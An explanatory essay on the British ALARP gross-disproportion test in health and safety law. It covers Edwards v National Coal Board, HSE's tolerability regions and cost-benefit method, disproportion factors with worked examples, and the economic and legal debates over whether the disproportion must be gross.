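# The ALARP gross-disproportion test when harms are only partly priced

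## What does British safety law ask of those who create risks?

British health and safety law requires a person or organisation whose work puts others at risk (the duty-holder) to reduce that risk. Under the gross-disproportion test, the duty-holder may refuse a safety measure on grounds of cost only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction the measure would bring. Once the duty-holder has taken every measure the test requires, the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, applies the test to everything from scaffolding to chemical works. The test predates HSE and comes from a 1949 lawsuit over a rock fall in a coal mine.

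### The duties and the burden of proof

The general duties are now in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Under section 2, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 3, it must also run its business so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose other people who may be affected to risks to their health or safety. These people include other firms' workers on the same site and families living next to it. Some self-employed people also owe the section 3 duty.

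An employer can breach section 3 without anyone being hurt. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in that section means the possibility of danger, and that a prosecutor need not show actual danger.

In the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, Parliament set employers a goal and let them choose how to meet it, which leaves a great deal to judgement. Section 40 departs from the usual rule of criminal law that the prosecution proves its case by requiring the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done.

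In February 1975 a Mr Skeet asked in Parliament whether the government would move the burden of proof back to the prosecution. Harold Walker refused for the Department of Employment, saying that the section made clear where the burden lay and that defendants would already have considered, as part of their statutory duty, what means of protection were practicable (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*). His reasoning assumes that duty-holders considered this beforehand and can show that they did. A duty-holder who never compared the risk with the cost of reducing it has little to show a court, so gaps in the evidence tend to count against the party that created the risk.

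### Edwards v National Coal Board

The gross-disproportion test rests on a case that the National Coal Board lost. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a mass of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree. The trial judge found that no inspection could have detected it.

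The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner of a mine to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner in breach could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. The road in this case was some four hundred yards long, and timber already supported its sides for about half that length. The claimant argued that the Board should have timbered the rest, and that the cost of doing so was legally irrelevant. The Board replied that there had been no sign of a defect at that spot, and that it could not prop every road in every mine in case of an unknown weakness. The trial judge agreed with the Board.

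The Court of Appeal reversed him unanimously, but it still treated cost as relevant. The Board could have relied on cost if it had proved its case, but it offered almost no evidence. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a short case summary from an advice organisation, recounts that the Board's officials had never considered whether supporting this roadway was reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Tucker outlined a defence the Board might have run. The Board had taken over the country's coal mines less than a year before the accident, and it could have tried to show that it had a plan for securing all the roads, that some areas came first, and that it could not reasonably have reached this pit in time.

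Two passages from the judgments are still cited. In the better known, Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must make a computation, weighing the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The defence succeeds if the owner can show "a gross disproportion between them", the risk being insignificant beside the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must make this computation before the accident, without the benefit of hindsight.

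In the other passage, Tucker said that the risk has to be weighed in every case against the measures necessary to eliminate it, and that the greater the risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost".

Asquith and Tucker described slightly different tests. Asquith required the disproportion to be gross. Tucker did not mention grossness, but said that a cost that excuses inaction against a small risk may not excuse it against a large one. HSE combines the two. The disproportion must always be gross, and the greater the risk, the larger the disproportion must be before it counts as gross. In its published principles for its inspectors, HSE acknowledges that no authoritative case law considers this second step, and that the courts have given little guidance on what "gross disproportion" means. Later judges have also criticised the Edwards wording.

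The judges also disagreed about how much of the Board's operations to consider when weighing cost against risk. Asquith thought the relevant question was the cost of timbering all the roads in the Board's mines, and found the evidence inadequate whether one considered all of them or just the one where Edwards died. Lord Justice Singleton considered only that road. Tucker looked mainly at the particular part of the mine, but also considered the owner's obligations as a whole. The choice can decide a case, since a precaution that is ruinously expensive across a whole system may be cheap at its most dangerous point. HSE now asks duty-holders to assess risk across the whole system and, where a measure would cost too much to apply everywhere, to check whether it is reasonably practicable at locations with a particularly high risk or a particularly low cost.

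### One test under two names

The statute uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), while engineers and risk analysts usually say ALARP. SFAIRP describes how far a duty extends and ALARP describes the level the remaining risk should reach, but an employer who has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce a risk has also made it as low as is reasonably practicable. Both phrases contain the words "reasonably practicable", which the Court of Appeal interpreted in Edwards, and HSE holds that the two phrases "call for the same set of tests". Its one exception is for formal legal documents, where a prosecutor must use the wording of the legislation. HSE reads some quite different wording in the same way. For example, the regulations on major accident hazards require "all necessary measures", which HSE treats as a duty to reduce the risk of a major accident to ALARP.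 These are the regulator's interpretations, and the courts make the final decision on what the law means.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, stresses that the test is weighted in favour of safety. The duty-holder is expected to adopt a measure unless it can show that doing so would be grossly disproportionate. HSE gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. A duty-holder cannot reject a measure because it is unable to afford it. HSE disregards a firm's size and finances because it holds that everyone should face the same standard.

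### Three regions of risk

Taken by itself, the test could allow a very dangerous activity if every precaution were expensive enough. HSE therefore applies the test within the tolerability framework, which it first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to the other hazards HSE regulates. Even if some individuals object to a risk, it is tolerable in this framework if society is willing to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, confident that the risk is worth taking and that someone is controlling it properly.

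The framework divides risks into three regions, and HSE attaches figures to the boundaries for one kind of harm only, which is death.

| Region | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What the gross-disproportion test does |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Nothing: the duty-holder must bring the risk down or stop, whatever the benefits |
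| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Decides which further measures the duty-holder must take |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 for either group | Usually excuses further measures, because they would achieve so little for their cost |

HSE says the regions differ in the principle that applies. At the top it applies a criterion of equity, under which nobody should have to bear so high a risk, however much it would cost to remove. Lower down, a criterion of utility predominates, and comparing costs with benefits matters most there. Relevant good practice, meaning the measures HSE accepts as meeting the law for a given hazard, is the minimum in every region. The statutory duty has no lower cut-off, so a duty-holder whose risk is already below one in a million must still take any further step that is reasonably practicable, as a very cheap one may well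 be.

HSE wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions, and describes its figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. It also concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction, about a twentieth of the limit for workers, and 1 in 388,565 in the service sector. Most industries therefore operate well below the level of risk at which HSE would forbid an activity, and the practical argument is nearly always about whether to reduce risk further.

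A low average risk does not always rule out further action. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from domestic gas use, averaged over the population of Great Britain, was about 1 in 1.5 million. That figure alone would make the risk broadly acceptable. But some of those deaths happened because landlords had avoided the cost of simple safety checks, and the victims were often young tenants. The public was concerned, and HSE responded with enforcement and publicity. HSE calls such reactions "societal concerns" and accepts that in this case they outweighed the low average risk.

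HSE regards an accident at a single major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from ministers' decision that the risk from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that it may not apply to quite different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

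### Putting risk and cost in one unit

Risks in the middle region still have to be weighed against the sacrifice needed to reduce them. In most cases HSE and duty-holders avoid an explicit comparison by following good practice. Where they cannot, common sense and professional experience are often enough. HSE uses a more formal comparison when the answer is less clear, often in high-hazard industries or where a new technology could have serious consequences. HSE acknowledges in its guide for staff that the comparison is difficult because risk and sacrifice are not usually measured in the same units.

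The standard solution is cost-benefit analysis, which expresses the costs and benefits of each option in one unit, usually money, and compares them. In an ordinary analysis, a measure is worth adopting only if its benefits exceed its costs, but under the gross-disproportion test the duty-holder must adopt it even when its costs exceed its benefits, unless the excess is gross. The ratio of costs to benefits at which the excess becomes gross is the disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for this factor, and it treats the result of any cost-benefit analysis as one consideration among several.

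In British public appraisal, analysts put a money value on reductions in the risk of death. They use a figure called the value of preventing a fatality, which is the sum assigned to a reduction in risk that would prevent one death on average. Suppose a measure lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average it prevents one death a year, though nobody can say whose, and analysts count the value of preventing a fatality as that year's benefit. The figure is a value for many small reductions in risk added together, not an estimate of what any particular person's life is worth.

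That price makes it possible to begin a calculation about falls from scaffolding, but other harms have no such price. In 2001 HSE listed several matters on which "no generally agreed values exist": how to weight the death of a child against that of an elderly person, or a death from a dreaded cause such as cancer, or the fear of affecting future generations irreversibly. A harm is unpriced if it has no agreed monetary value, even if its probability is well known. A risk is unquantified if nobody can estimate its probability with useful precision, whether or not the harm has a price. HSE constantly faces unquantified risks from hazardous substances, because there are often too few data to estimate how likely a given exposure is to cause a disease.

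Asquith weighed money, time and trouble against risk, without stating a unit for risk or requiring everything to be in pounds. But calling a disproportion gross is a claim about how much larger one side is than the other, which requires at least a rough idea of the size of both. This raises the question of how to weigh the two sides when part of the risk has no price.

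## How is the gross-disproportion test calculated?

The test is easiest to calculate when every harm has an agreed price, and HSE's published method starts from that case. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, written for inspectors who review a duty-holder's figures, reduces the test to one division.

Write C for what the measure costs the duty-holder, S for the money it saves the duty-holder, B for the value of the harm it prevents, and F for the disproportion factor. The duty-holder may refuse the measure only if

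**(C − S) ÷ B > F**

Rearranging this gives a spending ceiling of S + (F × B), and the duty-holder may refuse only if C exceeds it. The factor F multiplies only the prevented harm, B, and not the savings, S. With a factor of 10, each pound of savings raises the ceiling by £1 and each pound of prevented harm raises it by £10, so counting an item as one rather than the other can change the ceiling considerably.

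High-hazard industries often do the same calculation per death. They divide the net cost of a measure by the number of deaths it would prevent on average, which gives the cost of preventing a fatality. They then divide that cost by the value of preventing a fatality. A measure that costs £1 million and prevents 0.1 deaths on average costs £10 million per death prevented. If the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million, the ratio is 5. If death is the only harm counted, both versions give the same ratio.

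### What goes into the costs and the benefits

A duty-holder may count only the costs it bears itself: installation, training, operation, extra maintenance, and business lost if the plant has to shut solely for the work. It may not count spending beyond what the job requires, since a firm could otherwise rule out a sensible measure by costing an extravagant version of it. HSE also disregards the project's financial viability and the firm's ability to pay.

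Lost production has stricter rules. A firm can count output that a shutdown destroys for good, but often the output is only delayed, as when oil stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform. In that case HSE allows only "interest" on the delayed production, operating costs during the work, and any increase in operating costs at the end of the field's life. Suppose a platform sells £10 million of oil one year late. At 3.5% a year, the firm could count about £350,000 for the delay, not the full £10 million. If lost production is the main reason for rejecting a measure, the firm should also show that doing the work during a planned maintenance shutdown would not change the result.

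The benefits are counted more widely than the costs. They include every reduction in the risk of death, injury, ill health and, where the relevant regulations extend to it, environmental damage, whether to workers, the public or the wider community. Avoided evacuations, emergency call-outs and decontamination can count too. If a measure aimed at one kind of accident also reduces another risk, the duty-holder must count both reductions. HSE's method includes benefits to third parties but leaves out costs to them, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the whole of society would include. This tilts the result towards safety before the disproportion factor is applied.

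HSE adjusts the calculation when a measure moves risk from one group to another. Ventilation that draws fumes out of a workshop and into the street protects the workers but puts passers-by at some risk, so HSE subtracts the added risk to the public from the benefit. It does not subtract the new risk when it comes from a different hazard. A scaffold fan, a platform that catches falling objects, protects pedestrians but exposes the scaffolders who erect it to the risk of falling. The firm must provide the fan and must separately reduce the scaffolders' risk to ALARP. The firm should leave the fan out only if the scaffolders' risk would still be greater than the pedestrians' when both are properly controlled.

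Savings, such as lower running costs and avoided damage to the plant, are normally subtracted from the cost. HSE notes an exception for plants that serve safety, such as one that treats hazardous waste. The duty-holder might have to count the avoided cost of rebuilding such a plant as a benefit, which HSE acknowledges can favour safety because the disproportion factor then multiplies it. The required calculation excludes the firm's reputation, share price and customer base, although HSE observes that these often strongly influence investment decisions.

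### Why future costs shrink faster than future benefits

A safety measure tends to cost the most at the start, while its benefits arrive over decades. Analysts compare sums at different dates by discounting, which reduces a future sum by a set percentage for each year of delay. HSE uses a rate of at least 3.5% for future costs and savings and at most 1.5% for future safety benefits. At rates of 3.5% and 1.5%, £100 of maintenance due in 25 years counts as £42 today, and £100 of injury prevented in 25 years counts as £69.

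The difference comes from how the Treasury built its standard rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) breaks down the 3.5% rate in the government's appraisal manual into 0.5% for simply preferring to have things sooner, 1% for the risk of catastrophe, and 2% for economic growth. The Treasury included growth because it expected people to become about 2% richer each year, and an extra pound matters less to a richer person. But richer people also put a higher money value on their own safety. HSE therefore raises the value of preventing a fatality by about 2% a year in real terms before discounting it at 3.5%, which gives an effective rate of about 1.5%.

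The Treasury has since cut its standard discount rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). Its guidance of 28 October 2026 withdrew a separate 1.5% rate for health, according to *greenbook* (Coverdale, 2026), the manual for a software package that implements the Treasury's appraisal rules. The manual quotes the guidance's instruction that practitioners "should not use different discount rates for different types of proposals". HSE's pages still give 3.5% and 1.5%.

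The change may not close HSE's gap. HSE reaches 1.5% by raising the value of safety each year rather than by choosing a special rate for it. The components Coverdale lists for the new 3% imply growth of about 1.5% a year, so HSE would get 1.5% again if it repeated its subtraction with that figure.

### How large is the disproportion factor?

Choosing the factor takes judgement, unlike the rules so far, which are mostly bookkeeping. HSE provides no algorithm, so duty-holders have to argue for a figure case by case, perhaps by looking at what others have used for a similar hazard. People also disagree about whether any factor above 1 is justified.

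HSE does have rules of thumb. The oldest comes from its submission to the 1980s public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, and HSE's nuclear inspectors used that rule as their starting point. HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate, which dealt with major-hazard sites such as chemical works, published a sliding scale in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. Industry has its own conventions. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), recommends a single figure to members that have not already established their own.

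| Rule of thumb | Situation | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B submission | Workers | Up to 3 |
| Sizewell B submission | Members of the public, low risk | 2 |
| Sizewell B submission | Members of the public, high risk | 10 |
| Hazardous Installations Directorate | Close to the broadly acceptable region | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| Hazardous Installations Directorate | At the boundary with the unacceptable region | At least 10 |
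| UKOPA | Major accident hazard pipelines | 10 |

Between the two ends of the directorate's scale, the factor is a matter of professional judgement. Because the factor rises with the existing risk, the test can give different results at two sites for the same measure with the same cost and benefit. A cost-to-benefit ratio of 5 would favour the measure at a site where the risk is close to unacceptable, but would probably count against it where the risk is close to broadly acceptable.

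The directorate adds "possibly at least 2" because estimates of how often a major accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, in which case a ratio of 2 may be indistinguishable from a ratio of 1. A duty-holder who reports a ratio of 1.8 has therefore hardly shown that the cost exceeds the benefit, let alone that it is grossly disproportionate.

These figures are not fully consistent. The directorate uses a factor of at least 10 at the top of its scale, while HSE describes a factor above 10 as unlikely in a checklist example where 20 people could die. In practice, 10 seems to be a conventional upper figure, although no court has approved it.

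### HSE's chemical plant

HSE works through the whole method by calculating how much a company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk of a process exploding at its chemical plant. The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Its estimated chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has a lifetime of 25 years.

Over 25 years the yearly chances add up to 1 in 4,000. HSE multiplies the value of each harm, in 2003 prices, by the number of people and by that chance.

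| Harm | People | Value per person | Benefit of eliminating the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

At these prices, the explosion would cause about £37 million of harm. Allowing for its low probability reduces this to £9,283. HSE then applies a factor of 10 because the consequences are so severe, which gives a ceiling of about £93,000. A company that wanted a smaller factor would have to justify it. A factor of 3 would lower the ceiling to about £28,000.

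The directorate's sliding scale would not obviously produce a factor of 10 here if the company considered only the risk to individuals. The yearly risk of death from this explosion is at most 1 in 100,000 for anyone near the plant, which is a tenth of HSE's upper limit for members of the public and a hundredth of its limit for workers. The factor is high because many people could die at once. HSE believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect this.

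The 2003 prices are well out of date. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the average cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial, such as lost output. Other recent figures are close. Coverdale gives the Department for Transport's value as £2.153 million for 2024, and UKOPA reaches about £2.5 million by adjusting HSE's 2001 benchmark of £1 million for retail price inflation.

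At HSE's current value, preventing the deaths alone is worth £11,320, more than the entire 2003 total. The injuries are harder to update because HSE has changed its categories. It now uses a single average of £45,600 for all injuries that keep someone off work for seven days or more, so a permanent disability and a broken wrist are given the same value. Official road-casualty values group injuries differently and are much higher. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, whose table is in 2023 prices despite its title, gives £2,411,659 for a death, £271,003 for a serious injury and £20,892 for a slight one. The next table applies each set of values to the same explosion.

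| Values used | Deaths | Injuries | Total benefit | Ceiling at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's original example (2003) | £6,684 | £2,599 | £9,283 | £93,000 |
| HSE's current values, with its broad injury categories | £11,320 | £1,661 | £12,981 | £130,000 |
| HSE's 2003 values, all raised in line with the value for a death | £11,320 | £4,402 | £15,722 | £157,000 |
| Road-casualty values, with permanent injuries counted as serious | £12,058 | £10,530 | £22,588 | £226,000 |

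The third row is probably the fairest update because it keeps HSE's original distinction between permanent and temporary injury. It raises the ceiling by about 70%. But the gap between £130,000 and £226,000 comes almost entirely from how officials group injuries, and these harms have official prices.

HSE's example also leaves out discounting, for simplicity. If the company discounts the 2003 benefits at 1.5% a year, they fall from £9,283 to about £7,700 and the ceiling falls to £77,000. At 3.5%, the rate for costs, the ceiling would be £61,000. The lower rate for safety benefits therefore raises the ceiling by about a quarter.

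Uncertainty about the accident itself can matter more than any of this. HSE usually requires anyone who argues that a measure costs too much to do a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different assumptions. It warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious value, a threefold uncertainty means the ratio must be at least three times the disproportion factor to be a compelling reason to refuse. Suppose the company wants to reject a measure that would eliminate the explosion risk for £200,000, at 2003 prices. The ratio is about 21.5, roughly twice the factor of 10. If the true accident frequency is three times the estimate, the ratio falls to about 7, and the company would have to adopt the measure. With that uncertainty and no caution built into the inputs, the company could refuse with confidence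 only if the measure cost at least about £280,000.

### Two options for the same plant

The calculation so far applies to a single measure. A company often has to choose between several, and HSE's approach to that choice differs from standard economics. In a hypothetical example for the same plant, again at 2003 prices, the company can install only one of two measures. Option A costs £30,000 and removes 80% of the explosion risk. Option B costs £80,000 and removes 95%.

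| Illustrative comparison | Cost | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, against the present situation | £30,000 | £7,427 | 4.0 |
| B, against the present situation | £80,000 | £8,819 | 9.1 |
| The step from A to B | £50,000 | £1,393 | 36 |

(The benefits are percentages of the unrounded total, £9,283.50, which is why the last one is a pound more than the difference between the other two.)

At a factor of 10, both options pass when the company compares them with the present situation, where HSE says the comparison should start. HSE expects the company to implement the passing option with the lowest residual risk. That is B, which would leave a 1 in 2 million yearly chance of an explosion, compared with 1 in 500,000 for A. HSE also says the law rules out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option", which is a fair description of A.

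An economist would object that the company is paying £50,000 for £1,393 of extra safety. Option B passes only because its average cost is brought down by the risk reduction that A would achieve for much less. Removing the last 15% of the risk would never pass by itself. If the company could find a measure elsewhere as cost-effective as A, the same £50,000 would prevent about £12,400 of harm, nearly nine times as much. Even with the benefits raised in line with HSE's current value for a death, and the costs of both options unchanged, the step from A to B would still fail, because it would cost about 21 times its benefit.

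The objection has no practical effect when the more protective option is also good value at the margin. In UKOPA's example, which uses fictional figures, the operator of a suburban pipeline can patrol the route more often for £2,700 a year or lay protective slabs over the pipe for £3,125 a year. Compared with the present situation, the ratios are 4.1 for patrols and 3.4 for slabs. UKOPA does not calculate the ratio for moving from patrols to slabs, but its figures imply about 1.7, so the economist and HSE would both prefer the slabs.

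In UKOPA's rural example, comparing the options with the present situation could give a different answer from comparing them with each other. Measured against the present situation, slabs have a cost-benefit ratio of 10.1, which UKOPA calls borderline, and replacing the pipe with a thick-walled one has a ratio of 24.9, which it rejects as grossly disproportionate. On the same figures, the step from slabs to the new pipe has a ratio of nearly 200. Under HSE's approach, an operator with a factor of 25 would have to lay the new pipe because 24.9 is below that factor, and the comparison with the present situation doesn't show how little benefit the extra money buys.

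HSE's approach has some merit. The chemical company may keep the £50,000 it saves by choosing A, since the money does not go into a fund for cheaper safety measures elsewhere. The people beside the plant would bear four times as much residual risk under A as under B. A regulator that enforces a duty owed to those people has reason to care more about their risk than about the best use of safety spending across the country.

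But the approach also makes the answer depend on the order of events, which is harder to defend. If the company installs A this year, A becomes part of the present situation. Upgrading to B next year for another £50,000 would then have a ratio of 36, and the company could refuse, even though it would have had to choose B if it had considered both options at the start. An inspector might ask why the company overlooked B. The company might reply that HSE's guidance allows the lowest-risk option only where it avoids grossly disproportionate costs, and that the extra £50,000 is grossly disproportionate. The directorate's instruction to evaluate every option against the same baseline makes that argument difficult for an existing plant.

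For a new plant, HSE changes the baseline. It accepts that a designer cannot separate the cost of safety measures from the cost of building, so the comparison starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. If A is good practice for this kind of plant, the designer compares B with A, finds a ratio of 36 and may reject B. The test would then require B at the old plant but allow A at the new one, although HSE generally expects risks at a new plant to be no higher than at an old one.

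## Should the disproportion have to be gross?

The economist who objects to paying £50,000 for £1,393 of extra safety at the chemical plant is objecting to more than HSE's choice of baseline. At a disproportion factor of 10, the company may have to spend £10 to avert £1 of harm even when it has only one measure to consider. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, set out to resolve this apparent conflict between ALARP and conventional cost-benefit analysis, which would use a factor of 1. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015), in *ALARP and CBA all in the same game*, also noted that the two approaches seem to be opposite extremes. Since HSE uses cost-benefit analysis too, the dispute is about whether the factor should be higher than 1.

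### What a higher factor costs

The value of preventing a fatality is supposed to reflect what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. Suppose each of 100,000 residents would pay £20 a year to remove a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death on average. At a factor of 10, the company may have to spend £200 per resident on a measure that each of them values at £20. If the company gave each resident £100 instead, it would save money and the residents would be better off by their own valuation.

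Economists add that overspending in one place can lead to deaths in another. A factor of 10 means spending up to £20 million to prevent one death, and the same money would prevent ten if it went to measures costing £2 million per death. The strength of this argument depends on where the money would otherwise go. The owner of the chemical plant might keep it. But a publicly funded hospital or railway has a limited budget, so an expensive precaution against one danger leaves less money for reducing others.

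Nuclear power is somewhere in between. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), led by the economist John Fingleton, argued that disproportionate safety spending raises prices for consumers and costs for taxpayers. Delay also does harm. By the Taskforce's figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C, the station under construction in Somerset, would produce about 12 terawatt hours a year and could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions from gas. Regulators cannot take these losses into account in individual decisions, so their comparison understates what society loses when a precaution delays a reactor by a year.

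### Errors in the estimates

One reason to multiply the benefit is that it may have been underestimated. HSE accepts that estimates of how often a major accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten, and errors in the two directions do not cancel out. Suppose the true frequency is equally likely to be ten times the engineer's middle estimate or a tenth of it. The average is then (10 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or about five times the middle estimate, so a company that uses the middle estimate understates the expected harm about fivefold. If the estimate could be out by a factor of three, the company would understate the expected harm by a factor of about 1.7.

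An economist can accept all of this and still reject the factor. If the benefit estimate is too low, the company should replace it with the average and then compare benefit with cost at a ratio of 1. Applying a factor of 5 as well would correct the same error twice.

HSE's sliding scale also fits this justification badly. The factor rises with the level of risk, but engineers usually know less about rare accidents than about common ones, such as falls. A factor meant to cover error would often have to be largest for rare accidents, even where HSE's scale puts it close to 1.

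The argument is stronger when it rests on incentives. The duty-holder produces the estimate and saves money if the estimated benefit is small, so an inspector who cannot rebuild the whole model has good reason to demand a margin. The size of the margin should depend on how far the inspector can trust the figures. A duty-holder with a cautious, independently checked estimate should face a smaller one.

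### Many deaths at once

HSE used a factor of 10 for the chemical plant because 20 people could die together. The price of a death does not obviously include concern about many people dying at once. If analysts ask a resident what she would pay to reduce her own risk, she has little reason to consider whether 19 other people would die with her. If the public wants to spend more on avoiding large accidents, a value based on individual choices will leave out that preference.

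However, acting on that preference leads to more deaths. Suppose one measure prevents 0.2 deaths on average by reducing the chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people, while another prevents one death on average by making falls less likely. With a factor of 10 for the explosion and 2 for the falls, the test would require spending up to the same amount on each, twice the value of preventing a fatality, although the second measure prevents five times as many deaths on average. The workers at risk of falling could fairly ask why their lives count for less because they would die separately.

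A better defence of the factor is that a large accident does damage that separate deaths do not. It can empty a town, overwhelm hospitals or end public support for an industry. An economist would add those losses to the benefit of preventing the accident. Some of them have no agreed price, and the factor may stand in for those, but the right allowance would differ from one accident to the next.

### Who bears the risk and who keeps the money

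Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains or loses. If a company saves £80,000 by leaving its neighbours with £20,000 worth of risk, the result is a net gain of £60,000, even if the company pays them nothing.

The economists' appeal to what people would pay is weaker here, because it treats the neighbours as customers buying safety. They could equally claim that they were already entitled to it. The relevant sum would then be what they would demand to accept the risk, which is often more than they would pay to remove it, and some might refuse any offer.

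This is a good reason for a factor above 1 when the people at risk get nothing from the activity. It is a weaker reason for workers, who receive a wage. HSE's rule of thumb from Sizewell B partly reflects this difference by setting a lower maximum factor for workers than for the public. It is a weak reason on a railway where the passengers at risk also pay for the safety measures through their fares.

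It still does not explain why the factor should rise with the level of risk. Standard economic theory offers almost no help. Let p be a person's yearly chance of dying, w their wealth, and u(w) the satisfaction they get from that wealth if they live. Assume for simplicity that money is worth nothing to them once they are dead. Their expected satisfaction is (1 − p) × u(w), and the amount of money they would give up per unit of risk removed is

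**u(w) ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w)]**

where u′(w) is the satisfaction that one more pound would bring. If p rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, then 1 − p falls from 0.999999 to 0.999, and the amount rises by about 0.1%. Over the same range, HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate raises the factor from about 1 to at least 10.

The rise must therefore rest on the ethical view that someone already exposed to a high risk has a stronger claim to protection than someone who is nearly safe. That view is respectable and fits HSE's principle that nobody should have to bear too high a risk. But anyone who holds it should presumably care about a person's risk from every source, and HSE's scale covers only the risk under the duty-holder's control.

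These arguments justify paying more than a pound to avert a pound of harm in many of the cases HSE deals with, most clearly when a company would keep the savings and strangers would bear the risk. They do not support using a single scale for every case, and they give no particular reason to choose a factor of 10. Judges have instead asked what the words "reasonably practicable" require.

### The European Commission's challenge

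The European Commission challenged the British wording as too lenient and referred the case to the European Court of Justice on 21 March 2005. A 1989 European directive on safety at work requires employers to ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to their work, without adding "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to HSE, the Commission believed that the UK had implemented the directive defectively by including those words in section 2(1) of the 1974 Act.

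The Commission lost on 14 June 2007. The court reasoned in part that the directive did not require employers to be liable without fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British qualification breached it, according to *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (sally, 2007), a law-report summary on a legal library's news site. Bill Callaghan, chair of the Health and Safety Commission, welcomed the decision in HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007). But *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007), an article for lawyers, attributed the result to the Commission's failure to present a clear enough argument supported by evidence, and warned that the dispute might not be over.

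The case settled less than HSE's reaction might suggest. The Commission challenged the use of any such qualification, so its defeat left Britain free to let employers plead cost, but did not establish how large the disproportion between cost and risk has to be.

### Baker v Quantum

Opponents of the gross-disproportion test rely on a remark in *Baker v Quantum*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011. Mrs Baker claimed for hearing damage after her employer in the knitting industry exposed her to noise of about 86 decibels. An official code of practice from 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels but warned that keeping to it would not remove all risk. Her claim relied partly on the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

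The trial judge dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal reversed him, holding that employers had been liable under the Factories Act since January 1978. The UK Supreme Court (2011) then restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two.

In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith said that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before other considerations could outweigh the desirability of taking precautions. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment in the Supreme Court, called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". He said the employer simply had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

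Lord Mance objected to Lady Justice Smith's word "substantial", not to "gross", but the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reports that he criticised the phrase "gross disproportion". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, makes the same mistake and also attributes the view to the whole court. Confusing the two words matters less than it might seem, because a judge who thinks the statute does not require a substantial disproportion can hardly think it requires a gross one.

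But the remark does not bind other courts. In English law, a court's ruling binds lower courts only on the points needed to decide the case. The majority held that Mrs Baker's workplace had been safe by the standards of the time, so they did not need to decide whether protecting her hearing would have been reasonably practicable. Lord Mance acknowledged that whether the Court of Appeal had approached that question correctly did "not strictly arise". Lord Dyson expressly adopted the two paragraphs of Lord Mance's judgment before the remark, but not the one containing it. Lord Saville agreed with both judges in general terms. The Taskforce reports that people disagree about whether the remark is binding, but the argument that it does not bind is much stronger.

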